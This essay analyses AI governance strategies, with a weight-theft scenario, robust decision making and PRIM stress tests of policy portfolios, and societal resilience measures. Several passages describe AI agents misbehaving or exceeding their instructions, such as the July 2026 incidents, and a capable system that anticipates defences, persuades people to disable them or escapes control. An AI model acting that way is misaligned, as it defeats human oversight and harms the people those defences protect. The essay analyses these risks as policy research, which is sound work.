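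In week 3 the developer knows about the theft, but the government may not. California's SB 53 counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. Even if the developer had to report the theft, the 15-day deadline would not run out until week 5, after the weights were public. A 72-hour deadline like New York's would give officials a few days to warn banks and hospitals.

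By week 4 the adaptation buffer is gone. Based on the lag AISI measured on cyber, defenders could normally expect it to last roughly 17 to 30 weeks. If the thieves had taken the model just after it was finished, defenders would have had four weeks, and would have known about the danger for at most one week.

If a foreign government instead stole the weights and kept them secret, vetted access would still work against everyone else, and no public failure would prompt a response. But chip controls would lose part of their purpose, because that government would have a frontier model without the chips to train one (argued). Wiblin points out that if China is already stealing weights, it has more access to frontier models than the US government does.

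If the developer published the weights itself, most of the week 4 failures would happen immediately, though officials could learn of the plan in advance.

### When a failure strengthens the portfolio

An event that breaks one assumption can create the political will to repair others. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, which had no human wrongdoer behind it, California sued OpenAI for knowingly testing models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Senators from both parties also began work on an AI safety bill. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a report that they were motivated mainly by the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher worried about out-of-control AI.

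Chip policy reversed in a similar way. In 2025, Nvidia and the White House got an earlier chip bill removed from the defence bill, according to Eastland. In autumn 2026, reports linked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. On 1 December, Huang conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Two days later, the three new chip bills received final approval for inclusion in the defence bill. Evidence that chips were getting past the controls had helped build support for stronger ones (observed).

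Governments don't always respond this way. In June, apparently worried about cyber risks, the White House ordered a voluntary scheme to examine models before release. After the summer's incidents, it chose what Trump called corporate "self-policing", as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) recounts.

Wiblin expects that a much worse incident could make governments far more willing to act, but that the debate would then involve angrier voters and legislators who knew less about AI. He recommends drafting good legislation now, which seems wise because a bill written in the week after a disaster could easily copy an existing law's assumptions.

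Some actions help one policy and harm another. Easing chip controls might give China a reason to discuss an AI treaty (speculative). But it would also give more compute to Chinese developers, who publish many of the best open-weight models, so dangerous capabilities could spread faster (argued). The AI Overwatch Act would stop a president from trading chip controls away for farm purchases, but it would also make it harder to trade them for a treaty. Huang argues that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected market in which to improve its chips, and ASML's finance chief has made a similar argument about chipmaking machines.

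### Policies that support each other

Policies can also help keep each other's assumptions true. House Democrats have asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, according to National Law Review. If the companies comply, officials will know more about the most advanced AI systems, testers will know which dangers to look for, and export officials will have a better idea of which capabilities to protect. Export controls, in turn, help keep the most advanced AI development at companies that American lawmakers can question.

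This support makes policies more reliable on average, but it can also make them fail together more often. Suppose a reporting law works with probability 0.8, and a testing programme works with probability 0.7 on its own (these figures are again invented). The testers could use the reports in two ways.

| How testers use the reports | Testing works if the law works | Testing works if the law fails | Testing works overall | Both fail |
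|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| In place of their own search for dangers | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| In addition to their own search | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.06 |

If the testers stop doing their own searches, their programme works more often, but the chance that both policies fail doubles because the testers have given up their independent source of information. A small agency will be tempted to do this because reports from developers cost it much less than its own investigations.

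Governance strategies can also depend on each other in a circle. As a speculative example, if export controls on chips weakened and a Chinese company took the lead, American reporting laws would reveal less about the frontier. Testers would then have less information to work with, and officials would find it harder to show Congress why the export controls mattered.

### Signposts

Each driver has at least one sign that outsiders can measure. The warning levels below are judgements.

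| Driver | Sign | Latest reading | Warning level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability growth | Time for models to go from always failing AISI's hardest network to always succeeding | A few months | Less time than AISI needs to build a harder one |
| Rivalry | Whether the US keeps the 17 February 2027 licence deadline for rented chips | Not yet due | A delay or waiver as part of a trade deal |
| Federal policy | Number of model evaluations CAISSI publishes each quarter | None reported since July 2026 | Two more quarters without one |
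| Theft or release of weights | Lag between the best closed and open-weight models on AISI's cyber tests | 4 to 7 months | A sudden fall below one month |

AISI's tests are hard to fake, but CAISSI could raise its publication count with reports that contain very little. A delay to the rented-chip deadline would be easy to misread. It could be part of a bargain, since China's suspension of its minerals ban ends three weeks before the deadline, but a court could also block the rule for unrelated reasons. The lag would reveal a stolen model only if someone had posted it online. Outsiders will probably learn about a secret theft only if the company or an intelligence agency tells them.

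## Stress-testing a portfolio across many futures

An analyst can find out which assumptions could make a whole portfolio fail by checking every combination of them. She can do this by hand for five yes-or-no assumptions, but she needs a computer for dozens of assumptions, some of them quantities such as a lag in months. RAND's method for the larger problem is robust decision making, which builds on assumption-based planning.

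The method is for deep uncertainty. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) defines this as a situation where decision-makers don't know, or don't agree on, how actions lead to consequences or how likely future events are. Policy analysts usually predict the future first and then look for the best plan for it. If people dispute the prediction, they end up arguing about that instead of the plan, and if they all accept a wrong prediction, they choose a plan that fails.

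Robust decision making starts from the plan:

1. Frame the choice by agreeing on the goals, the options, the uncertainties and what counts as failure.
2. Run each option through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time.
3. Find the conditions that separate the futures where an option fails from those where it works.
4. Compare what each option gains and costs.
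5. Revise the options and repeat.

A robust option does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, though it may not be the best option in any of them.

### A water plan in 200 futures

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies water to a part of Southern California where cities are replacing farmland. Its 2005 plan relied on 75 percent more groundwater and 600 percent more recycled water, and ignored climate change. In 2007, RAND helped the agency test the plan in 200 simulated futures. The agency counted the plan as failing if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 percent above the original estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 futures.

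RAND varied six uncertain factors, and three of them explained the failures. The plan failed only when rainfall dropped by at least 10 percent, the amount of rain soaking into the region's aquifers dropped by at least 3 percent, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. Checking one assumption at a time would have missed the problem, because all three had to happen together.

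The agency then considered taking the same first steps but checking the gap between supply and demand every five years, and taking corrective action if the gap grew too large. This change alone reduced the failures to about 30. The agency also decided to recycle more water and store more from wet years, which reduced the failures to 25. A longer list of improvements would have removed almost all the failures but would have been harder to carry out.

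RAND reported these results from its own model. The revised plan copes with more of the futures the analysts simulated, but how it performs in practice won't be fully known until 2030.

### Three policies in 32 futures

The same approach works on a very small AI portfolio. Suppose five assumptions can each be true or false, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible futures:

- tests are informative
- developers cooperate
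- dangerous capabilities spread slowly (slow diffusion)
- the United States and its allies control the chip supply
- governments have enough capacity

All three policies in the portfolio need slow diffusion. A testing gate, which blocks the release of a model that fails a safety test, also needs informative tests and cooperation. Vetted access also needs cooperation, and export controls also need chip control. Any one working policy is enough to prevent the harm.

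All three policies need slow diffusion, so the portfolio fails in all 16 futures where diffusion is fast. In the other 16, it fails only if developers don't cooperate and chip control is lost, which happens in 4. In total, the portfolio fails in 20 of the 32 futures.

A government that dropped the testing gate would still have 20 failures. The gate needs everything that vetted access needs, plus informative tests, so it never works when vetted access doesn't.

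### Coverage and density

Scenario discovery means searching many simulated futures for the few conditions that best explain where a policy fails. *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant, 2009) presents it as a way to show decision-makers which conditions they need to hedge against.

A box is the group of futures that meet a set of conditions, such as "diffusion is fast". *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (Kwakkel, 2018) gives two measures of how well a box explains the failures. Coverage is the share of all failures that fall inside the box. Density is the share of futures inside the box that are failures. A box explains the failures poorly if it misses many of them (low coverage) or includes many futures without failure (low density).

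| Box | Futures | Failures | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast diffusion | 16 | 16 | 80% | 100% |
| No cooperation | 16 | 12 | 60% | 75% |
| No chip control | 16 | 12 | 60% | 75% |
| No cooperation and no chip control | 8 | 8 | 40% | 100% |
| Weak government capacity | 16 | 10 | 50% | 62.5% |

"Diffusion is fast" is the best of these. Government capacity has no explanatory value, because its density matches that of the full set of 32 futures. None of the three policies depends on government capacity.

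Kwakkel adds interpretability, which is better when a box has fewer conditions. Policymakers can remember and monitor one or two conditions, but hardly ten.

### How PRIM finds a box

With thousands of futures and dozens of factors, nobody can list every box. Analysts often use the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which works like this:

1. Label every simulated future as a failure or a success, and start with a box that contains them all.
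2. Try cutting a thin slice off each end of each factor's range, such as the 5 percent of futures with the lowest rainfall. Make the cut that most improves the density for the number of futures lost.
3. Repeat, which produces a series of smaller and denser boxes. Stop when the box reaches a minimum size.
4. Try adding thin slices back, in case an earlier cut removed too much.
5. Choose one box from the series, weighing coverage, density and simplicity.
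6. Set aside the futures in that box and search the rest for another.

The method is called "patient" because it cuts only a little at a time, which leaves room to correct a poor early cut. EMA Workbench, an open-source software package for such studies, sets both the slice and the minimum box at 5 percent by default.

PRIM can't trim a thin slice from a yes-or-no assumption, so in the 32-futures example each cut removes half the box. The starting density is 62.5 percent, or 20 failures in 32 futures. Keeping only the futures without cooperation, or only those without chip control, would raise it to 75 percent. Keeping only those with fast diffusion raises it to 100 percent, so PRIM makes that cut and stops. It then searches the 16 futures with slow diffusion and, after two more cuts, finds the last 4 failures, where cooperation and chip control are both missing.

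The analyst's choice in step 5 matters a lot. TMIP-EMAT, a package for transport planners, selects the densest box by default. In its worked example, that box has a density of 99.6 percent and takes six conditions to describe, but it covers only 21 percent of the cases of interest, so a planner who accepted the default would miss most of them.

PRIM also assumes that failures fit into boxes, each defined by a separate range for each variable. Suppose a policy fails whenever capabilities spread faster than governments can prepare. If capabilities took six months to spread, the policy would fail if governments needed nine months to prepare, but not if they needed three. Because failure depends on how the two times compare, PRIM could only approximate the boundary with several boxes.

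### Replacing the testing gate

Since the testing gate adds nothing in this example, a government could spend the money on a policy that depends on a different assumption. The table keeps vetted access and export controls and replaces only the third policy.

| Third policy | What it needs | Futures where everything fails |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 20 |
| Testing gate | Informative tests, cooperation, slow diffusion | 20 |
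| Resilience | Government capacity and slow diffusion | 18 |
| Resilience | Government capacity and cooperation | 16 |
| Resilience | Government capacity only | 10 |

Government capacity holds in 10 of the 20 futures where the other policies fail, so a resilience policy that needs only government capacity prevents 10 failures. If the policy also needs slow diffusion, perhaps because defenders take years to prepare, it prevents only 2. If it needs developers to tell defenders what is coming, it prevents 4.

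A policy's name is therefore a poor guide to how much the policy adds. All three versions are called "resilience", but one is five times as useful as another by this count.

### Counts are not probabilities

The original portfolio fails in 20 of 32 futures, which would imply a 62.5 percent chance of failure only if all 32 were equally likely, and there is no reason to think they are. If each assumption had a 90 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, the portfolio would have a 10.9 percent chance of failing. If slow diffusion had only a 20 percent chance and the rest stayed at 90 percent, the chance of failure would be 80.2 percent. Real assumptions also aren't independent, since a single driver such as commercial rivalry can make several of them false.

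The count also depends on how analysts divide up their assumptions. Suppose they split slow diffusion into two assumptions, one for cyber capabilities and one for biological ones, and every policy needs both. The portfolio now fails in 52 of 64 futures, or 81 percent, even though neither the policies nor the danger has changed.

The mix with capacity-only resilience fails only in futures where the original mix also fails, so it is at least as safe whatever probabilities the futures have. If the two mixes cost the same, a government could choose between them without agreeing on how likely each future is. Most real choices are harder because each option works in some futures where the other fails, or because the safer one costs more.

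### Regret and the price of robustness

Analysts often compare options by regret, which is how much worse an option does in a given future than the best available option would. Under the minimax-regret rule, they choose the option whose largest regret across the futures is smallest.

Suppose the harm costs 100, the original mix costs 10, and the mix with capacity-only resilience costs 25. All three figures are invented.

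| What happens | Futures | Total cost, original mix | Total cost, resilient mix | Regret, original mix | Regret, resilient mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both mixes work | 12 | 10 | 25 | 0 | 15 |
| Only the resilient mix works | 10 | 110 | 25 | 85 | 0 |
| Both mixes fail | 10 | 110 | 125 | 0 | 15 |

The resilient mix is better under minimax regret, since its largest regret is 15 and the original mix's is 85. The original mix is better under two other reasonable rules. It has the lower cost in the worst case, 110 against 125, because the government has spent less on policies that failed, and it is the better choice in 22 of the 32 futures. If the goal is to keep regret below 20 in as many futures as possible, the resilient mix is better again, because it does so in all 32.

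This is the most practical objection to robust portfolios. In 22 of the 32 futures, the government would have paid an extra 15 for nothing, and opponents of the spending could say so. In the water case, too, the plans with the fewest failures were the hardest to carry out.

The analysis can at least show what people must believe for the extra cost to be worthwhile. On average, the resilient mix is cheaper if there is more than a 15 percent chance that it alone works. If every assumption has a 90 percent chance of holding, that chance is just under 10 percent, so the extra money would be poorly spent. If the chance of slow diffusion is instead 20 percent, it rises to about 72 percent. Officials who can't agree on an exact probability may still agree on whether it is above 15 percent.

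Lempert and colleagues describe a 2007 debate in the US Congress over whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. RAND varied 17 uncertain factors and found that two mattered most to whether the guarantee would save taxpayers money: the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and how much Congress would pay uninsured owners after such an attack. Two government agencies had assumed Congress would pay nothing, and so concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. Under almost any other assumption, the guarantee would save them money, and Congress renewed it.

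### What researchers have tried for AI

RAND has applied parts of this approach to AI. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) draws on assumption-based planning to describe eight scenarios about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Each scenario pairs centralised or decentralised development with one of four outcomes: AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its rivals, weakens both, or is never completed because development stops.

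The researchers tested and revised the eight scenarios through 26 interviews, and chose them for their impact rather than their likelihood. They acknowledge that the set isn't exhaustive and may reflect the blind spots of the experts they interviewed, most of whom worked on AI. The scenarios can broaden a planner's thinking, but they don't show how often a given mix of policies would fail.

RAND also runs exercises in which participants respond to an AI crisis, as Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential*. These exercises can expose confusion about who is in charge, which a simulation might miss, but each one covers only a single future.

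Other RAND researchers have argued for planning without a single forecast. Chorev and Predd say nobody can know what course AI will take, so leaders should be ready to adapt their plans whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about the technology. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a strategy for the United States that is meant to work whatever path AGI takes. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the AI race or slow it down.

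A June 2026 proposal called for software or a consultancy that would let AI policy think tanks test their plans in tens of thousands of simulated futures. Its author knew of nobody doing this for AI governance. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (May 2026) had already brought simulation to the field, but no published study seems to have tested the whole portfolio of AI governance strategies across many futures to find which assumptions make it fail.

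The closest attempt since then relies on human ratings. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, applied the principles of robust decision making to four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, and biological and cyber threats involving AI. For each kind, they chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm was intentional, and looked for a scenario to match each of the eight combinations. They then rated which government capabilities each scenario would require.

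The researchers' ranking of capabilities stayed much the same under most decision rules. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top, which suggests that governments could start there before agreeing on how much risk to accept. But when the researchers counted only capabilities that could decisively change the course of a crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios, while containing deployed models qualified in 32 percent, the highest share.

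They also found that some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities they rated, with no substitute for any of the 12, so a response missing even one of them would fail.

In this pilot, Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and they say they consider the specific ranking tentative. The study is better evidence that a small team can do this kind of work than that its results are right.

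### When the model is wrong

The result of a stress test can depend on one disputed judgement in the model behind it. The 32-futures example assumes that export controls need slow diffusion, but the earlier coding of actual policies coded this dependence only as "partly". If export controls needed chip control alone, the portfolio would fail in 12 futures instead of 20. Its main weakness would also change from fast diffusion to a lack of chip control, because "no chip control" would capture all 12 failures with a density of 75 percent, while "diffusion is fast" would capture only 8 with a density of 50 percent.

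Analysts can respond by trying several models. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) does this for climate policy, where researchers disagree about both the structure of the models and their inputs. It compares policies across many model structures and ranks them by minimax regret. In the AI example, switching from the testing gate to capacity-only resilience halves the failures under both versions of export controls, from 20 to 10 or from 12 to 6, so the halving deserves more trust than the individual counts.

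Trying several models doesn't reveal an assumption that all of them leave out. The 32 futures leave out whether a human wrongdoer is behind the harm, as many analysts would have before July 2026. Suppose vetted access also needs a human wrongdoer, while the other two policies don't. Adding this assumption doubles the number of futures to 64, and the testing gate is no longer redundant, because it is the only policy that works in 2 of them. An analyst who had missed the assumption would have recommended scrapping the gate.

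The choice of scenarios can introduce a similar bias. According to Mengesha and colleagues, 12 of the 15 scenarios that the US government once used for emergency planning involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards that threat. If the scenarios aren't weighted, the most common kind has the most influence on the result.

A popular model could even make AI policies more likely to fail together. According to the June proposal, if several think tanks adapted the same base model, their plans might share whatever it left out. Separate teams with separate lists of assumptions would reduce that danger but probably not remove it, given how often Knight and Leveson's students made the same mistakes without speaking to each other.

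## Societal resilience as a hedge

Societal resilience is society's ability to resist, absorb and recover from harm by AI, whoever built the system. A hospital with offline backups can restore its records after a cyberattack whether the attacker used a closed model, a downloaded one or no AI at all. Such defences could still protect people if tests, disclosure laws and vetted access all failed. But in the simulated futures, a resilience policy was worth far less if it depended on slow diffusion or developers' cooperation, and some real measures depend on both.

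### The main arguments

Bernardi and colleagues describe harm from AI as a chain of five links. Somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use does some initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Controls on frontier models act on the first two links. The alternative, which they call adaptation, accepts whatever developers have built and released, and acts on the other three. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving up secret files. The company could avoid some attacks by making staff contact details harder to find, and defend against the rest by training staff to spot the emails. It could also limit the damage by keeping false documents on its servers, so that a thief can't trust what he steals.

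The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they tell governments to centre their strategy on resilience and reject policies that limit who can get powerful AI. In a later essay for the institute, they explain that such limits rely on a single chokepoint, so one discovery that made models much cheaper to train could undo them.

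In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes developing protective technology faster than harmful technology, without giving central authorities more power. He wants tools that keep people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge", because he thinks the danger often comes from central authorities.

RAND researchers argue for resilience in terms of national strength. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects frequent AI accidents because companies are adding unpredictable agents to systems that are already complex and tightly connected. A country that loses less to accidents could then overtake one that developed advanced AI first. Frelinger and Mueller designed their resilience strategy to deter war, drawing on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

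These writers disagree most about whether resilience should replace controls on frontier models. Bernardi and colleagues want both, but the two are hard to separate in their plan. To help defenders anticipate new threats, it calls for capability tests before release, reports on compute use, incident reports and staged release. If developers stopped cooperating, the frontier policies would fail and defenders would also lose much of the information they need.

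### Finding flaws and fixing them

Software security has the most measured results. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find flaws in their own software before attackers did. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects.

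| Stage, by 22 May 2026 | Serious flaws in open-source projects |
|---|---|
| Estimated by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

Maintainers had fixed 14 percent of the serious flaws reported to them. The reported flaws include some that nobody had checked, because some maintainers asked for raw findings. Anthropic says the low share is partly because the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw had barely begun, but it also says that the security world was already overloaded and some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) cites research that helps explain the delay. In 94 percent of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90 percent of the code added in a year.

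Companies fix their own code faster. Customers of Anthropic's security product patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using a model already on sale. OpenAI reports that people marked more than 70,000 findings from its scanner as fixed, and that software judged another 500,000 fixed. These are the sellers' own counts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) says Anthropic released too little detail for anyone to check its claims, and argues that Mythos is no better than other models at finding flaws.

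Patching works only if defenders fix flaws before attackers exploit them, so it depends on AI capabilities spreading slowly. Publishing a fix even helps attackers for a while, as the Firefox attacks built with GLM-5.3 showed. Basic precautions such as multi-factor login, safer default settings and full activity logs depend less on this, because they make attacks harder to carry out or easier to detect even if a particular patch comes too late. Defenders can take these precautions without an AI developer's permission or a closed model.

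### Early access for defenders

Programmes like Anthropic's give defenders a strong model before attackers have one. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to its programme, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the two tiers of its Daybreak programme. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around a general model, while Daybreak Red offers models trained for security work. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers.

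All of this depends on the developers' cooperation, because Anthropic and OpenAI decide who gets access, on what terms and for how long. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the best cyber tools, and its first 200 partners are at most 0.1 percent of that number. But many of these partners maintain software that other organisations use, so their fixes reach far beyond the partners themselves.

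The programmes also need a lead over open-weight models. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Its own researchers said such models had arrived by September, though outside tests leave this in doubt. If the researchers were right, the partners who joined in June had a head start of about three months. If one of those partners found a flaw in someone else's software on its first day and reported it immediately, the 90 days for fixing it would have lasted until 31 August.

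The programmes also need the US government's consent. In June, ten days after the expansion, a government order barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which took both models offline. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says its other models were unaffected, so partners probably kept access to Mythos Preview. But a similar order about that model would have stopped the programme partway through its work. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls would be awkward for a programme that spans more than 15 countries.

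Early access also creates a risk. In OpenAI's test of advanced cyber requests, such as building a chain of attacks, the Daybreak Red model GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 percent, compared with 1.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI therefore verifies identities, monitors use and requires individual users to have hardware security keys. These checks do less to stop an approved user's agent from exceeding its instructions, a risk OpenAI acknowledges.

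Even so, the benefits can outlast the head start. Once users have installed a patch, it keeps working after attackers get an equally good model or the developer closes the programme. A defender who uses the model only to watch for intruders gets no lasting benefit.

### Backups and manual fallback

A backup is needed only after something has gone wrong, so its owner doesn't have to predict which model will cause the problem. Jackson recommends that operators of essential services keep ways to run them without AI, such as alternative communications and manual controls. He also suggests "firebreaks", such as a cap on how many orders an AI agent can place in an hour, which would contain both accidents and attacks.

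Each organisation can do most of this alone. The main obstacle is the cost of maintaining the old system alongside the automated one and keeping staff who know how to use it. Companies that adopt AI to save money will be tempted to cut both. Jackson warns that a service redesigned so that it can't function without AI would be extremely difficult to restore.

Firms may also underinvest because their neighbours do. A factory gains little from a backup control system if the local power company has none and an attack cuts off the town's electricity. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the proposed answer was for businesses to organise protection together, with regional or national leadership if necessary. Backups therefore benefit from a capable government but don't depend entirely on one. Even when everyone invests, backups can't undo some harms, such as data theft.

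### Defences against biological attacks

An AI model can supply instructions for making a virus, but an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. DNA synthesis screening is aimed at the materials. A company that sells synthetic DNA compares each order with sequences from dangerous organisms and investigates any match. The comparison doesn't depend on where the customer got the sequence, and it would also work on an order placed by an AI agent.

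Screening needs the cooperation of DNA suppliers rather than AI developers. But an attacker has to find only one supplier that doesn't screen, so voluntary screening by 95 percent of suppliers could leave most of the danger in place. Closing that gap requires governments that can find the remaining suppliers and make them screen, ideally in every country where suppliers operate. AI could also weaken screening that checks only for known threats, because it might miss a new sequence designed to do the same damage. The people who update the screening would benefit from knowing early what new models can design.

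Masks and cleaner air work without anyone identifying the pathogen. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that fades within two months because buildings filter their air and 60 percent of people wear masks or stay at home when a test tells them to. His story is fiction, but the arithmetic behind it is sound. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, filters halve that number, and masks and isolation cut transmission by 60 percent among the 60 percent of people who comply (all invented figures apart from the compliance rate). Each case then leads to

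3 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.96

new ones, and the outbreak shrinks. Without the filters the figure would be 1.92, and without the masks and isolation it would be 1.5, so the outbreak would grow either way.

Air filters and mask stockpiles require no cooperation from AI companies. But they take time and money to put in place, so people would be unprotected if a dangerous capability arrived first. Governments can speed up installation and stockpiling through building rules and bulk purchases, though a school or employer can also act alone.

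Disease surveillance looks for outbreaks, for instance by testing sewage. In ten RAND exercises about an AI-generated virus released by accident, 119 officials, analysts and other experts ranked better surveillance and early warning as the most important capability to build (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026). The ranking reflects informed opinion, not a measurement of how well surveillance works, but the case for surveillance is strong because early outbreaks grow so fast. If cases double every three days, detecting an outbreak nine days sooner means responding when there are an eighth as many cases.

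Surveillance can provide a warning even if AI developers don't. But it relies heavily on the state, which has to fund laboratories in years when nothing happens and then act quickly on a result that may be a false alarm.

### Crisis response plans

A plan for one expected crisis may fail in a different one. Influenza topped Britain's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but the country's pandemic plans didn't account for people without symptoms spreading Covid-19, as Mengesha and colleagues point out. They also note that the national risk assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away, which leaves out much of what people fear from advanced AI.

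In their pilot study, they asked whether a government could use each response capability quickly enough without having prepared it. They judged that in the vast majority of cases it couldn't. Biological and cyber crises looked somewhat better, because existing institutions such as health agencies and cyber response teams could do part of the work. Loss of control over AI and concentration of power looked worse. The ratings are tentative, but the pattern makes sense, since countries have no similar institutions for dealing with an AI system that escapes.

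AI companies' own plans have a related gap. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind concentrate on prevention. They set clear triggers for decisions inside each company but lack explicit responses for cases that cross categories, such as a cyberattack that disables safety systems in a biology laboratory. The companies, cloud providers and officials might not discuss how to respond until a crisis has begun. Mengesha attributes the gap to incentives, since everyone benefits from good preparation but whoever pauses a product or keeps staff on standby pays for it.

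He proposes a public registry to deal with this. An authority would publish a set of scenarios, and developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans, then revise the scenarios after drills and real incidents. Companies might post a bond and lose it if they failed to act as promised. The proposal draws on experience in fields such as nuclear safety, but it has no results of its own yet.

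Plans for AI crises depend on more of the portfolio's assumptions than backups do. The registry works only if developers file honest plans and the authority can judge them. Jackson notes that emergency managers may have to shut down part of a data centre to stop a harmful agent, and that they might not be able to identify the right part in time unless local AI firms have prepared. Even a well-rehearsed shutdown doesn't stop copies of a model that people have downloaded.

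### When the attacker has the advantage

Defenders have to deal with every flaw, because an attacker needs to find only one. A company that fixes 99 percent of 500 serious flaws still has five left. Defense may be even harder in biology, because a new virus could spread around the world before anyone had a vaccine.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply with the history of automated bug-finding. For years, free tools have found software flaws on a scale no human could match, yet they became a core part of defence. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did because they had deeper access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that teenagers once took down major shopping sites. They also accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now.

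Their example supports long-run optimism about well-staffed software companies. It applies much less to biology, where nobody can protect everyone overnight the way a company can update its software. It is better in biology to favour measures that work without first identifying the pathogen, and to keep trying to prevent attacks. Backups serve a similar purpose in cybersecurity because they limit the damage from the five remaining flaws.

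### An excuse to neglect prevention

Politicians who can point to backups and filters may feel less need to restrain AI companies. This worry is realistic, since Narayanan and Kapoor recommend dropping some restrictions in favour of resilience. They count it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies. But if developers don't pay for resilience, the costs fall on taxpayers, hospitals and volunteer programmers. One of Buterin's suggestions would shift the costs further by making the owners of equipment liable if an AI system takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. That would encourage better security, but it would also make some victims of hacking pay for the damage. He would also consider liability for users, for companies that offer AI services and, with more reservations, for developers.

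Accepting resilience as a hedge doesn't require giving up prevention. Climate policy funds both mitigation and adaptation, and Bernardi and colleagues cite a figure of about 27 percent for adaptation's share of climate finance. Mengesha still considers prevention the better investment against existential risk, but adds that a society with no resilience has to rely on prevention alone, even when prevention can't be perfect. Charging frontier developers for part of the cost of resilience, as New York does for its AI office, would also weaken the incentive to use resilience as an excuse for neglecting prevention.

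### Loss of control over very capable systems

Ordinary defences caught some of the misbehaving agents in July 2026. But a much more capable system might anticipate such defences, attack several at once or persuade people to switch them off.

Supporters of resilience largely concede this point or doubt the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They acknowledge that some forms of resilience, such as encouraging open models, might make a superintelligent system harder to control, and they would pursue those forms cautiously, ready to change course. Their other recommendations, including early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, don't carry that risk.

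Buterin found AI safety researchers' reply to his original proposal the most compelling. They argued that advanced AI might arrive within a few years, before the defences were ready. If liability proved too weak, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed an approval every week. This might give the defences more time, but only if nearly all such chips, including Huawei's, contained the mechanism, so his emergency plan again assumes that somebody controls the chip supply.

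The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues also supports this objection. The only capabilities needed in the most extreme scenarios but not in merely catastrophic ones were ways to contain compute, models, deployment and infrastructure. These resemble frontier controls much more than they resemble backups or masks. The objection is therefore mostly right, and resilience is a hedge against misuse, accidents and limited loss of control.

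### Measures ranked by shared assumptions

The table starts with the measures that share the fewest assumptions with controls on frontier models. The codes are judgements, and "partly" counts as half a "yes".

| Measure | Needs warning or slow spread | Needs AI developers' cooperation | Needs closed weights | Needs state capacity |
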